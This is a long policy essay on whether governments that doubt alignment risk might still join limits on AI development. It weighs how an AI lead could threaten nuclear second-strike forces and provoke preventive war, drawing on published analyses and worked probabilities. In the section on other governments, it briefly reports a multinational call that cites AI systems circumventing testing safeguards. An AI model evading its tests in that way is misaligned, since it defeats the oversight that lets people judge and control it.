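# Limits on AI development, military supremacy and the risk of great-power war

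## The argument and the decision it bears on

Capability restraint means deliberately slowing, capping or stopping the development of more capable artificial intelligence (AI). The usual case for it rests on alignment risk, the risk that advanced AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and escapes human control. A second case, concerning war and the balance of power between states, appears in Joe Carlsmith's essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but speaks only for himself in the essay. He wrote that "even nations unconvinced of alignment risks would plausibly have reason to participate" in arrangements to restrain AI. Their reason would be to lower the risk that one nation "makes a break for military supremacy" and the risk of a great-power war fought to prevent it.

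Carlsmith makes this claim in one sentence of a passage about whether restraint would concentrate power in too few hands, and does not develop it. He says that weighing how different forms of restraint would affect the concentration of power is beyond his purpose. He also warns readers who favour restraint because of alignment risk against assuming that it helps with other risks in the same way. For instance, technical knowledge seldom goes backwards during a pause, but the distribution of power could easily get worse. Earlier in the essay he imagines an actor that thinks alignment risks are unreal, and supposes that it might race whatever others did and might refuse even a deal under which everybody slowed down. That is hard to reconcile with the later claim unless the fear of supremacy and war is strong enough to change such an actor's mind, and he does not argue either way.

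Other writers have developed parts of the idea. Katzke and Futerman (2024) started from two assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence: that it would provide a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put their survival first. They argued that the same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risks of great-power conflict, losing control of the AI and undermining liberal democracy. A government that doubts alignment risk can set aside loss of control, but the other two dangers remain. It should be more careful with their conclusion that cooperation is achievable, which they reach by treating the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do so. Loss of control would hurt the winner as well as the loser, so without that risk a state that expects to win has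 less reason to hold back.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) likewise count three dangers: being overtaken by a rival, triggering a war, and losing control. They regard the first two as familiar from past arms races, and call any analysis that ignores the third "drastically incomplete". Work on treaties often takes the third danger as a premise. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), for example, assumes that the signatories treat the risk from AI as comparable to the risk of nuclear war in the 1960s. Its conclusions may not hold for a government that does not share that view.

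Carlsmith's claim can persuade a government that doubts alignment risk only if that government expects AI to become very powerful and its makers to keep it under control. People who dismiss alignment risk because they expect AI to remain a modest technology have no reason to fear that it will bring anyone supremacy either. Confidence in control makes the strategic danger worse, because a superintelligence that reliably obeys its owner is a better weapon than one that might not.

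### Terms

AI capabilities are the tasks a system can do, such as writing software or finding weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks, and how well it does them. Developers raise them partly by using more training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They also find better algorithms, which get the same performance from less compute. Large-scale compute needs specialised chips, big buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can monitor it more easily than they can monitor ideas. Carlsmith notes that many proposals for restraint focus on compute for this reason.

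Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that such a system might surpass people by as much as people surpass frogs. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence almost the same way, and warn that advances in AI could upset the balance of power and make great-power conflict more likely.

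Military supremacy, which many authors call "decisive strategic advantage", is an advantage so great that no rival could resist or effectively retaliate. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examines how China might see such an American lead. In its account, China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone has artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning that the Communist Party loses power or the country stops being a great power. The threat depends on the size of the gap rather than on any particular level of AI, so China would probably be safe if its systems stayed nearly as good as the American ones. The gap could widen quickly, though, if one side automated AI research and its systems began to build their own successors. Carlsmith himself is uneasy about how freely people assume that a lead in AI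 turns into supremacy. He thinks such talk could do harm if it is misleading, and perhaps even if it is accurate.

In a preventive war, the attacker strikes now because it expects to be much weaker later. This differs from a pre-emptive attack, which is meant to forestall a strike that the attacker believes is imminent. The victim of a preventive war may have no hostile plans, because the attacker is responding to the victim's growing power.

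A country can restrain AI development alone or together with others. In an earlier essay, *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith defined capability restraint as the ability to steer and restrain AI development when safety requires it. A government worried about supremacy wants the same ability for a different purpose, and that purpose affects which states need to use it. A leader, the state ahead in AI, can calm its rivals by slowing down alone, though it gives up some of its lead. A follower, the rival behind it, gains no protection by slowing down alone, because the leader carries on. The argument is therefore mainly about a restraint regime, an arrangement among several states to limit AI development and to check and enforce the limits.

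Carlsmith describes a spectrum of regimes for limiting AI development, from wholly voluntary ones to limits that a single dominant country imposes on everyone else. To enforce imposed limits, that country would need something close to military supremacy, which is what a worried government feared in the first place. Carlsmith lists this among his central concerns about restraint.

### Two routes to war

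Carlsmith's sentence is about a war to stop a country from pulling ahead. Restraint might prevent that war but cause another, fought to enforce the limits on AI development. Two hypothetical cases show the difference.

Suppose no limits exist and the leading country's AI systems have begun to do most of its AI research. Its rival was six months behind in January and is two years behind by December. The rival's intelligence service reports that within eighteen months the leading country may be able to find the rival's missile submarines and shoot down any missiles they manage to launch. The leading country has threatened nobody, but it cannot prove how it will use its advantage. The rival's cabinet decides that it would rather fight a bad war now than be helpless later, and it fires conventional missiles at the leading country's three largest data centres. The leading country cannot tell in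 the first hour whether nuclear warheads are on the way, and it fires back. If both countries had accepted a cap two years earlier, while their systems were close in capability, the cabinet might never have faced an eighteen-month deadline.

Now suppose they did accept the cap, and that their agreement permits either side to disable a data centre that breaks it. In the third year, the leader's satellites detect heat from an undeclared building beside one of the follower's missile bases. The follower says the building is for weather forecasting but refuses to let inspectors in because of the base. The leader cuts the power with a cyberattack and, when the generators start up, bombs the site. The raid destroys some of the base's air defences, and the follower takes it for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. The building may really have been for weather forecasting. Without the agreement,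 the leader would have had little reason to bomb it, since one more data centre would have made little difference between two countries that each had dozens.

In the first case, the danger comes as much from what governments believe as from what is true. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments can therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead and by how much. The paper adds that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis. A preventive war could thus break out over a supremacy that was never attainable, so limits that reassured both sides could be useful even if neither could attain it.

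Advocates of restraint know about the second danger. Carlsmith says that the more a regime relies on cyberattacks or physical strikes against dangerous projects, the greater the risk of conflict, possibly between great powers. He still thinks the threat of such attacks may have to back an agreement in case cooperation breaks down, and suggests that members might deliberately build their approved data centres where they are easy to hit.

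Enforcement may also extend to countries that never signed. The draft text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have each member assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" by other members to prevent dangerous development in non-member states. The same paper notes that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea did so after leaving it. A state that stays out of an AI agreement may therefore be quite capable of retaliating if attacked.

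Some attacks would both enforce the agreement and prevent a shift in power, such as an attack on a member that attempts a breakout, abandoning the limits to gain a lead before others can respond. An adviser can sort most cases by asking whether the attack would have happened without the agreement. If so, the regime failed to prevent that war but did not cause it.

The two routes can go into one rough sum. Let *p* be the probability of a preventive war if no limits exist, *r* the probability of such a war that remains once limits are in force, and *e* the probability of a war that the limits themselves cause. Counting only the first war to break out, limits lower the total risk when

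*r* + *e* < *p*.

As a hypothetical example, if limits cut the risk of preventive war from 10% to 4% but add a 3% risk of war over enforcement, the total risk of war falls to 7%. If enforcement adds 8% instead, the total rises to 12%, even though the limits reduce the risk of preventive war by the same amount. The risk of supremacy has to be assessed separately, because a government can escape either war or submission to a stronger rival by accepting the other. Two governments that agree on every probability might still choose differently, depending on which outcome they fear more.

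### The governments concerned

The United States and China matter most. Carlsmith assumes that a coalition would need at least one of them, and considers it a key question whether both would join willingly or one would have to pressure the other. American policy leans towards racing. Donald Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI first. Rendall and colleagues cite both, and judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

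Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that in September the United States and China agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits regularly and to open a channel for serious incidents, though it was unclear which incidents would count. In November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither agreement limits how capable AI systems may become. The rule on human involvement governs how weapons are used, so a country could obey it fully and still build a decisive lead.

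The other nuclear powers are Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Some are American allies, but all rely on weapons that a large enough lead in AI might make less valuable, and all could do great damage to an attacker. Carlsmith doubts that every country would sign up willingly even if things went well, citing North Korea.

Most countries have no frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. They can neither win the race nor stop it by force, but they can lend legitimacy to a regime of limits, host inspectors or data centres, or offer a refuge to developers who want to avoid the rules. Many governments outside the two leading powers already want more international control. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had asked for mandatory testing and a possible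 international oversight body. Their call, also published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), mentions AI systems that have circumvented testing safeguards, so at least part of the motive is worry about controlling AI.

Poorer states also want access to computing power. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that, at a summit in Barbados in November, the UN Secretary-General urged governments to develop a multilateral framework within a year. Participants asked for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control and for shared regional pools of AI chips. A regime that limited the leaders in AI but gave poorer states no access to computing power would meet only the first request.

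### The adviser's questions

An official advising a government that doubts alignment risk has seven questions to answer. The order matters because a firm "no" to an early question can make some later ones pointless.

1. Could a lead in AI become military supremacy? Much depends on second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons that would survive a first attack and could be fired in return.
2. Would rivals go to war to stop the leader? They might submit instead, or try to catch up, or steal what they need. Their beliefs about supremacy count here even if the adviser thinks those beliefs wrong.
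3. Does the government gain more from joining a regime than from racing? Carlsmith's essay contains a game between two countries that favours restraint under some conditions, but its payoffs rest on the risk of extinction, and a doubter has to work them out again without it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests that the answer may depend sensitively on the gap between the leading state and the next one at the moment of signing.
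4. What should the limits cover, in what ratio between the countries, and for how long? A freeze preserves the leader's advantage, while a common ceiling lets followers catch up.
5. Can members find out whether anyone is building in secret? Carlsmith thinks research on algorithms much harder to monitor than large data centres.
6. Can they enforce the limits without starting the war described in the second scenario? Hendrycks and colleagues place their hopes in sabotage deterrence, in which states threaten to disable any AI project that makes a bid for supremacy, and which needs no treaty.
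7. What should the government do while no limits are in force? A leader may still be able to offer reassurance, by taking steps that show it will not use its power to destroy its rivals, and a follower has to decide how much such steps are worth.

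## Judging whether a lead in AI could become military supremacy

Large advantages in wealth and conventional arms do not by themselves let one nuclear power dominate another. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), two researchers from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot force Russia to give way on anything it considers vital, because Russia could answer with nuclear weapons. Russia's second-strike force gives it this protection. A lead in AI would bring military supremacy over such a state only if it let the leading country destroy the state's second-strike force or make it useless.

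Before nuclear weapons, intense conflict between great powers resembled a wrestling match, writes the political scientist James Fearon in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) from the research organisation RAND. Size, strength and skill decided the outcome. Between nuclear powers, he writes, conflict resembles an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. Anyone who expects AI to bring supremacy has to show how it would make size, strength and skill decisive again.

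### What a disarming attack requires

Nuclear powers usually spread their weapons so that no single attack can reach them all. Missiles in silos are at known positions but can launch within minutes of a warning. Other missiles move on trucks or submarines. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026), a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, lists what an attacker must do: find and destroy the submarines and mobile launchers, hit every silo, stop the rival from launching on warning, and shoot down any missiles that survive. The attacker's leaders must also overcome their reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

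Pimpale thinks these obstacles have held because overcoming them is too expensive, not because it is physically impossible. His longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, cites a secret American study from 1983, which concluded that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might have destroyed all 1,398 Soviet silos. By his account, the United States could also track almost all Soviet missile submarines in that period. If he is right, one of the two largest nuclear forces was more vulnerable than most people realised, even to an attacker without AI.

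His scenario for the 2030s requires AI that does most engineering work cheaply and a rival that lacks such AI, but not superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, does expect superintelligence. *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) argues that it would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technical edge over Iraq in 1991. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. The comparison shows what a technical lead can do to a conventional army, but it shows little about the harder problem of defeating a nuclear-armed rival, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

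Hendrycks and colleagues are on the same side of the dispute. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hendrycks and colleagues comparing a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors who overthrew the Aztec empire. The paper calls this family of views the "dominance doctrine". The doctrine assumes that the winner can control its AI, so it describes the future that worries a government with no fear of alignment risk.

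### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines are the hardest targets. Pimpale expects an attacker to search for them with a large constellation of radar satellites, which can sometimes detect the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Satellites carrying lasers could detect even stationary submarines down to about 200 metres, though only in clear weather. Both methods give only brief sightings, so underwater drones would have to follow each submarine after a satellite found it. Drones cannot yet operate independently enough to do this, but he expects AI to change that.

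Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that better analysis would overcome the physical limits on detecting submarines. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, and sound travels through it in complicated ways. The ocean is also noisy and growing noisier as shipping increases, while modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. A defender can make the search harder by jamming sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Fearon relays a suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of enemy vessels.

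The defender may not have enough time to put these countermeasures in place. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that the class should serve until late in the century. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI in *AI and International Security*, imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. In their example, before the last of the twelve planned submarines first deploys, the science of detecting it is already fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of its service. The example assumes this acceleration, but it shows why a navy could lose this contest even if every countermeasure on Fearon's list would work, because a new class of submarine takes much longer to arrive than new decoys, which can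 be ready in a year or two.

AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers. Governments collect more satellite images than their analysts can examine, and Winter-Levy expects trained models to shrink the area an attacker has to search and bomb. Lalwani responds that the defender could use cheap countermeasures, such as netting over roads, dummy vehicles, tunnels and short moves at night or under cloud. In a crisis, the defender could also shoot down some of the satellites.

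The state of alert matters at least as much as the quality of the sensors. Pimpale notes that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons during peacetime, and that most countries have only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea. An attack without warning would therefore face only a handful of hidden submarines and many targets at known locations. The attack would be far harder if the defender had become suspicious and sent its launchers into the countryside and its submarines to sea. Dispersal costs much less than building new weapons, and a follower could order it as soon as it saw the leader preparing to attack.

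### Silencing the commanders and stopping the survivors

A defender that sees missiles coming can fire its own before they land. In Pimpale's scenario, the attacker tries to strike before the defender has time to do so. Missiles from submarines close to the coast could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, and he estimates that leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a reply. Cyberattacks could add to the confusion, although he doubts that anyone could hack the warning systems outright. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that autonomous weapons might knock out command posts unusually fast.

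States prepared long ago for the loss of their leaders. British submarine captains carry a "letter of last resort" with instructions for that event, and the Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system meant to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed the leadership. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. Fearon also observes that an attacker can disable communications only for a while, and would still have to destroy the weapons before the orders got through. A successful cyberattack would mostly give the attacker minutes or hours. That could help if the attacker's missiles were already in flight, but would be of little use on its own.

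Missile defence would let the attacker miss a few targets, so it matters more than its present quality suggests. Pimpale says it "makes the whole scheme viable". Today the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of hitting a missile. Pimpale imagines thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit.

His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar the other side spends. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the defence loses. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's costs stayed the same, the defence would win. But that is a hundredfold fall, and he forecasts in his article that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would only make the two costs equal, assuming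 the rival adds no decoys.

Pimpale may be right that AI would lower costs, but the accounts he cites leave even the tenfold fall in doubt. At two American rocket companies, research and development takes 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales take 21% or 22%. If AI did all of this work for free, 31% to 51% of today's costs would remain, so total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, the cost of materials, components and manufacturing would also have to drop by about 70% to 80%. Pimpale gives a reason to expect some of that drop. A device that tells a satellite which way it is pointing can sell for over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. Much of the price pays for design and testing, which AI could make cheaper.

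Geography also raises the cost of missile defence. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that takes superintelligence seriously, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile reliably, because most of them would be over the wrong part of the planet at any given moment. It also notes that torpedoes, stealth bombers and smuggled bombs would pass beneath the interceptors. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon believes it did so partly because it was worried about American missile defence.

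### Doing it all at once without a rehearsal

China has about 600 nuclear warheads, according to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*. If a first strike destroyed 95% of them, 30 would remain. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that even 30 surviving warheads would deter most leaders from attacking, since they could destroy many cities. Russia's arsenal is several times larger, so destroying 95% of it would leave more warheads.

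Missile defence would then have to deal with the 30. Suppose the United States fired all 44 of its present interceptors, two at each of 14 warheads and one at each of the other 16, and that each had a 55% chance of a hit. About ten warheads would get through. If better defences stopped each warhead with a probability of 90%, three would get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 30 would be

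0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%.

To have a 95% chance of stopping every warhead, the defence would have to stop each one with a probability of about 99.8%. Aschenbrenner cites the interception of "99%" of 300 Iranian missiles fired at Israel as a sign of what superior technology can do. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the 1% that got through would have caused three nuclear explosions.

An average can also mislead, because surviving warheads come in clusters. Winter-Levy says a single submarine may carry as many as 200. An attacker that found every silo, every truck and all but one submarine could still lose the war.

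The separate tasks compound one another in the same way. Suppose an attack needs five things to go right: finding the submarines, finding the mobile launchers, destroying the silos in time, paralysing the commanders, and intercepting the survivors. If each has an 80% chance and they are independent, all five succeed with a probability of

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

The attacker would need about a 99% chance of success at each of the five tasks to reach 95% overall. The calculation understates the attacker's chances in one respect, because the tasks are not independent. AI good enough to find submarines would probably be good at finding trucks too, and strong missile defence would make up for some failures in other tasks. In the extreme case where the same conditions decide all five tasks, the overall chance of success rises to 80%, which still leaves a 20% chance of nuclear retaliation.

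Fearon's main argument is that nobody could measure these percentages beforehand. A disarming strike would combine thousands of uncertain steps in an operation no one had ever tried, against an opponent working to stop it, and no real test is possible. Simulations are only as reliable as their assumptions. Even a trial run of a cyberattack on a nuclear command network might start the war. Fearon uses "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, broadly enough to include superintelligence, and argues that some limits apply to any intelligence. For example, if a general picks a plan by tossing a coin in a private room, a machine with no access to the room cannot predict the choice. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, adds that a newly deployed military AI might have blind spots, which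 a motivated enemy would look for.

This is a strong argument against a calm leader launching a surprise attack, but a weaker one against coercion. Pimpale describes a leader that builds its forces in the open and lets the rival draw its own conclusions. Such a leader never needs to carry out the attack, and the rival cannot test its own second-strike force either. A rival that puts its chance of retaliating at 50% might give way on issues over which it would once have risked a crisis. It would still have a reason to resist demands that threatened its survival, since the leader would face the same 50% chance of retaliation.

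Building openly would put the leader at a disadvantage, however, because 100,000 interceptors and a fleet of radar satellites would give the follower years of notice. Pimpale thinks a leader might disguise some of this, for example as data centres in space. But the easiest attack in his analysis is a surprise attack, and the defence needed to make it safe is the most conspicuous part of the plan.

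### Routes around the nuclear forces

A leader might outgrow its rival economically instead of targeting its missiles. Aschenbrenner thinks economies with superintelligence could grow by tens of percent a year. If two economies start at the same size and one grows 30% a year while the other grows 3%, the first will be about ten times as large after ten years. The American economy already exceeds Russia's by a larger ratio, and this has not given the United States command over Russia. Winter-Levy and Lalwani cite the starker case of North Korea, which resists pressure from the United States and South Korea even though their combined economies are about a thousand times larger than its own.

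*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* replies that growth gradually wears the rival down. On this view, nuclear weapons only give a state time, which it has to use to build AI and better forces of its own. The essay's conclusion therefore depends on the rival. China probably could not be disarmed, because it has its own AI industry and would keep repairing its deterrent. Russia has a huge arsenal but little ability to compete in AI, and might decline until it collapsed politically, as the Soviet Union did. Smaller nuclear powers have fewer warheads and depend more on others, so they would be the easiest to subdue. Fearon would object to the last point, since he regards North Korea as quite secure against invasion. The two positions are compatible, because a small arsenal may prevent an invasion this year but fail to keep a state independent for thirty years.

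A patient leading state could also make many small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war, or weaken its rival's industry with attacks it could deny. The danger is that nobody knows which demand would provoke a nuclear war. AI that could reliably manipulate foreign leaders would remove this danger. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to AI capable of mind control, but adds that the world might then have worse problems than nuclear strategy.

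The two sides come closest to agreeing about cyberattacks as a route to supremacy. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider them the most plausible way to interfere with a nuclear response, and Weisiger thinks cyberattack is the field where AI is most likely to outperform people. But Weisiger points out that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reasons to try. AI also can't reliably get into a system that has no connection to an outside network.

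Codebreaking could give a leader a different kind of advantage. If its AI found a weakness in an encryption standard that many governments use, and the leader kept the discovery secret, it could read its rivals' military communications. The rivals might not learn for years that their messages were exposed.

A mathematical discovery that broke strong encryption would weaken one of Fearon's reassurances, that such encryption would protect nuclear command systems. But he proposed combining encryption with printed tables of random codes, which no mathematical discovery can break if the sender and receiver keep the tables secret and use each code only once. The leader in AI would also lose its advantage as soon as a rival made the same discovery or changed its codes.

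New weapons could also change the auction that Fearon describes, but only if they prevent retaliation, which greater destructive power alone does not do. Aschenbrenner mentions engineered diseases, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage nuclear forces from inside an opponent's country, and ways to deactivate warheads from a distance. Fearon objects to arguments that assume AI could do anything physics allows, because the only sensible policy they support is destroying every AI project at once. His objection is fair, but it does not rule out surprises, so an adviser should leave some probability for a method nobody has thought of.

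### The size of the lead and how long it would last

Pimpale puts the American lead over China in AI at about seven months. He adds that China could easily overtake the United States, and that a longer race would favour China, whose stronger industry helps it make chips and power data centres.

Outsiders can run benchmarks, or standard tests, only on the models that companies release. If American companies keep their best models private for longer than Chinese companies do, the American lead will appear to shrink while it is growing, and a foreign government watching benchmark scores would be falsely reassured.

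A seven-month lead would have to grow for Pimpale's own plan to produce military supremacy. He estimates that a country would need two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into the ability to disarm a rival. If the gap stayed at seven months, the follower would have AI as good as the leader's original system for at least 17 months of a two-year programme, and could use it to design countermeasures.

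The main reason to expect a lead to grow is the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research and the resulting systems improve it further. Amadori and colleagues describe the strongest version, in which the country with the better AI also improves its AI faster once AI does most of the research, so any lead widens and nobody can catch up. IAPS adds that the leader could use its advantage to interfere with rivals' AI projects and to build up its own industry and forces.

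A lead of the same length can become more valuable if research speeds up. If automation made research ten times as fast, a rival seven months behind would be missing what used to be nearly six years of discoveries. This is why Aschenbrenner says a lead of a few months could be decisive. If progress later slowed, perhaps because the easy discoveries had run out, the follower would have closed most of the gap seven months later. The follower would be in most danger after research sped up and before it caught up.

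How fast research can go depends on the parts that AI does not speed up. Pimpale cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI takes over a fraction *f* of the work and makes that part *s* times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*).

If AI did 90% of the work instantly while the other 10%, such as running experiments, took as long as before, research would go ten times as fast. If AI instantly did only a quarter of the work, research would go a third faster. The gain therefore stays small until AI does most of the work, and then rises steeply. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably already visible, but they note that brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production.

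Theft could shrink a lead. Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win, complained in 2024 that American laboratories were so poorly protected that China could steal their key algorithms or finished models. A country that stole an automated researcher could start its own intelligence explosion, though it would get less out of the copy if it had fewer chips to run it on. Pimpale attributes the closeness of today's laboratories partly to leaks and to staff who change jobs, and expects governments to stop much of this once they treat AI as a matter of national security. Better security would therefore make a lead last longer, which would give rivals a reason for concern.

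Armies also adopt new technology slowly. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mainly on how well armed forces assimilate it. Slow adoption gives the follower more time if the leader cannot deploy its inventions, and less if the follower cannot deploy its countermeasures. Winter-Levy describes a race between how fast AI progresses and how fast threatened states adapt.

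American military supremacy over China seems unlikely while the US lead in AI stays under a year. A Chinese lead of the same length would be no more useful against the United States, which has a larger arsenal. Supremacy would become a serious possibility if one country automated most of its AI research, kept the results from leaking, and gained a lead of several years over a rival that was slow to react. Each condition is plausible, and the second and third partly depend on policy. A nuclear power without a strong AI industry is in a worse position, because it is already far behind and has less chance of catching up.

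### Signs that should change the estimate

Several of the relevant developments are visible from outside, at least in part.

| What to watch | Raises the estimate | Lowers the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the leading countries' models | It lengthens from one release to the next, or the leader stops releasing its best models | It stays at a few months, with unreleased models included |
| AI's share of AI research | It keeps rising in one country, and the time between major advances shrinks | Experiments or chips hold progress back, or both countries automate together |
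| Interceptors and radar satellites | The leader deploys thousands and its cost per interceptor falls below the cost of a missile | Programmes run late, or decoys defeat them in tests |
| Submarines | Navies find drones following their boats on patrol | Patrols remain undetected in exercises against the newest sensors |
| Rivals' nuclear forces | They change slowly while the leader's AI improves | They add mobile launchers, decoys and weapons that missile defences cannot stop |
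| Security at AI companies | Leaks and thefts become rare | Rivals keep obtaining algorithms or whole models |

Some of the signs in the last column are already present. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to modernise their nuclear forces, including by deploying more strategic weapons. That should make each of them harder to disarm, but it also makes any failure of deterrence more dangerous.

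Other changes would leave few traces. Winter-Levy warns that a rival might not notice when the United States began using AI to process its intelligence, because the satellites would look the same. A government can therefore miss a real shift in the military balance, or suspect one that has not happened. In another chapter of the RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not those beliefs are true. Weisiger thinks supremacy very unlikely but accepts that military AI could destabilise politics if leaders believed exaggerated claims about it.

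An adviser therefore needs to estimate both how likely supremacy is and how likely the rival thinks it is. If the adviser puts the chance of supremacy within ten years at 5% and the rival's cabinet puts it at 40%, the rival will prepare for war or peace based on its own figure. Pimpale expects such beliefs to change policy long before anyone builds the interceptors, as worried states enlarge their arsenals, shorten the time allowed for decisions and rely more on launching at the first warning.

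## Estimating whether rivals would go to war to stop the leader

A war between a leader and a follower would leave both worse off than many settlements they could have reached without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, called this the central puzzle about war. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, gives the example of a state with an 80% chance of winning a war. Its rival could hand over about 80% of whatever they are disputing, and both would avoid the losses of a war. Fearon found two convincing reasons why sensible governments might miss such a deal. Each side may be hiding information about its strength, or one side may be unable to commit itself to keeping the deal.

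### Hidden strength

Governments know more than outsiders do about their own weapons and willingness to fight, and they can gain by exaggerating both. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50%. The two estimates added up to far more than 100%, which made a compromise hard to find. Japan's superior intelligence service gave it better information, but Japan could not use that information to change Russian minds, because the Russians would not have believed a boast and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it.

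AI gives governments even more to hide. Delaney points out that outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre much more easily than they can learn which algorithms it runs. If a leader's AI had found a way into a rival's command network, the leader would face the same problem as Japan, because demonstrating the weakness would let the rival fix it.

In her RAND collection with colleagues, Sarah Kreps suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer than a slow one. She thinks the main danger lies in a long period of ambiguity before AI reaches human level, when states can easily misjudge one another. But ignorance is not the only cause of war, and openness does not help a follower that correctly sees it is about to lose its deterrent. Delaney, who favours more transparency, concedes that a government could also become more worried as it learned more about its rival's AI.

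### Promises that the leader cannot bind itself to keep

The other cause, a commitment problem, can lead to war even when both governments know everything about each other. In Fearon's account of preventive war, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival can dictate the terms, not because it expects an invasion later. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders were worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia might have liked to promise moderation in the Balkans in return for peace, but there was no point because nobody could have enforced that promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear contributed to the First World War by making Berlin more willing to run risks in a crisis that also had other causes.

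Military supremacy would make the problem as bad as it can be. Governments keep treaties partly because other countries can punish cheating by cutting trade or military cooperation, and Delaney notes that a country with supremacy could ignore such punishment. Even if the leading country sincerely intended to share the benefits of its AI and the follower believed it, the follower's independence would still depend on the goodwill of whoever governs the leading country in twenty years.

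### A worked example

The following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose that everything two states dispute is worth 1 a year, and that the follower values each year at 0.9 of the year before. Owning everything for ever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The follower would win a war today with a probability of 0.5, and the damage would cost it 0.2 a year. On average, war brings it 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 a year, which is worth

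0.3 × 10 = 3.

If the follower keeps the peace, the leader will gain supremacy within a year and can then take everything. The most the leader can offer is everything for this one year, which is worth 1 to the follower. Attacking is worth 3, so the follower attacks. Both states would have preferred a permanent deal that gave the follower 0.4 a year, worth 4 in total, but the leader would have no reason to keep to it after the first year.

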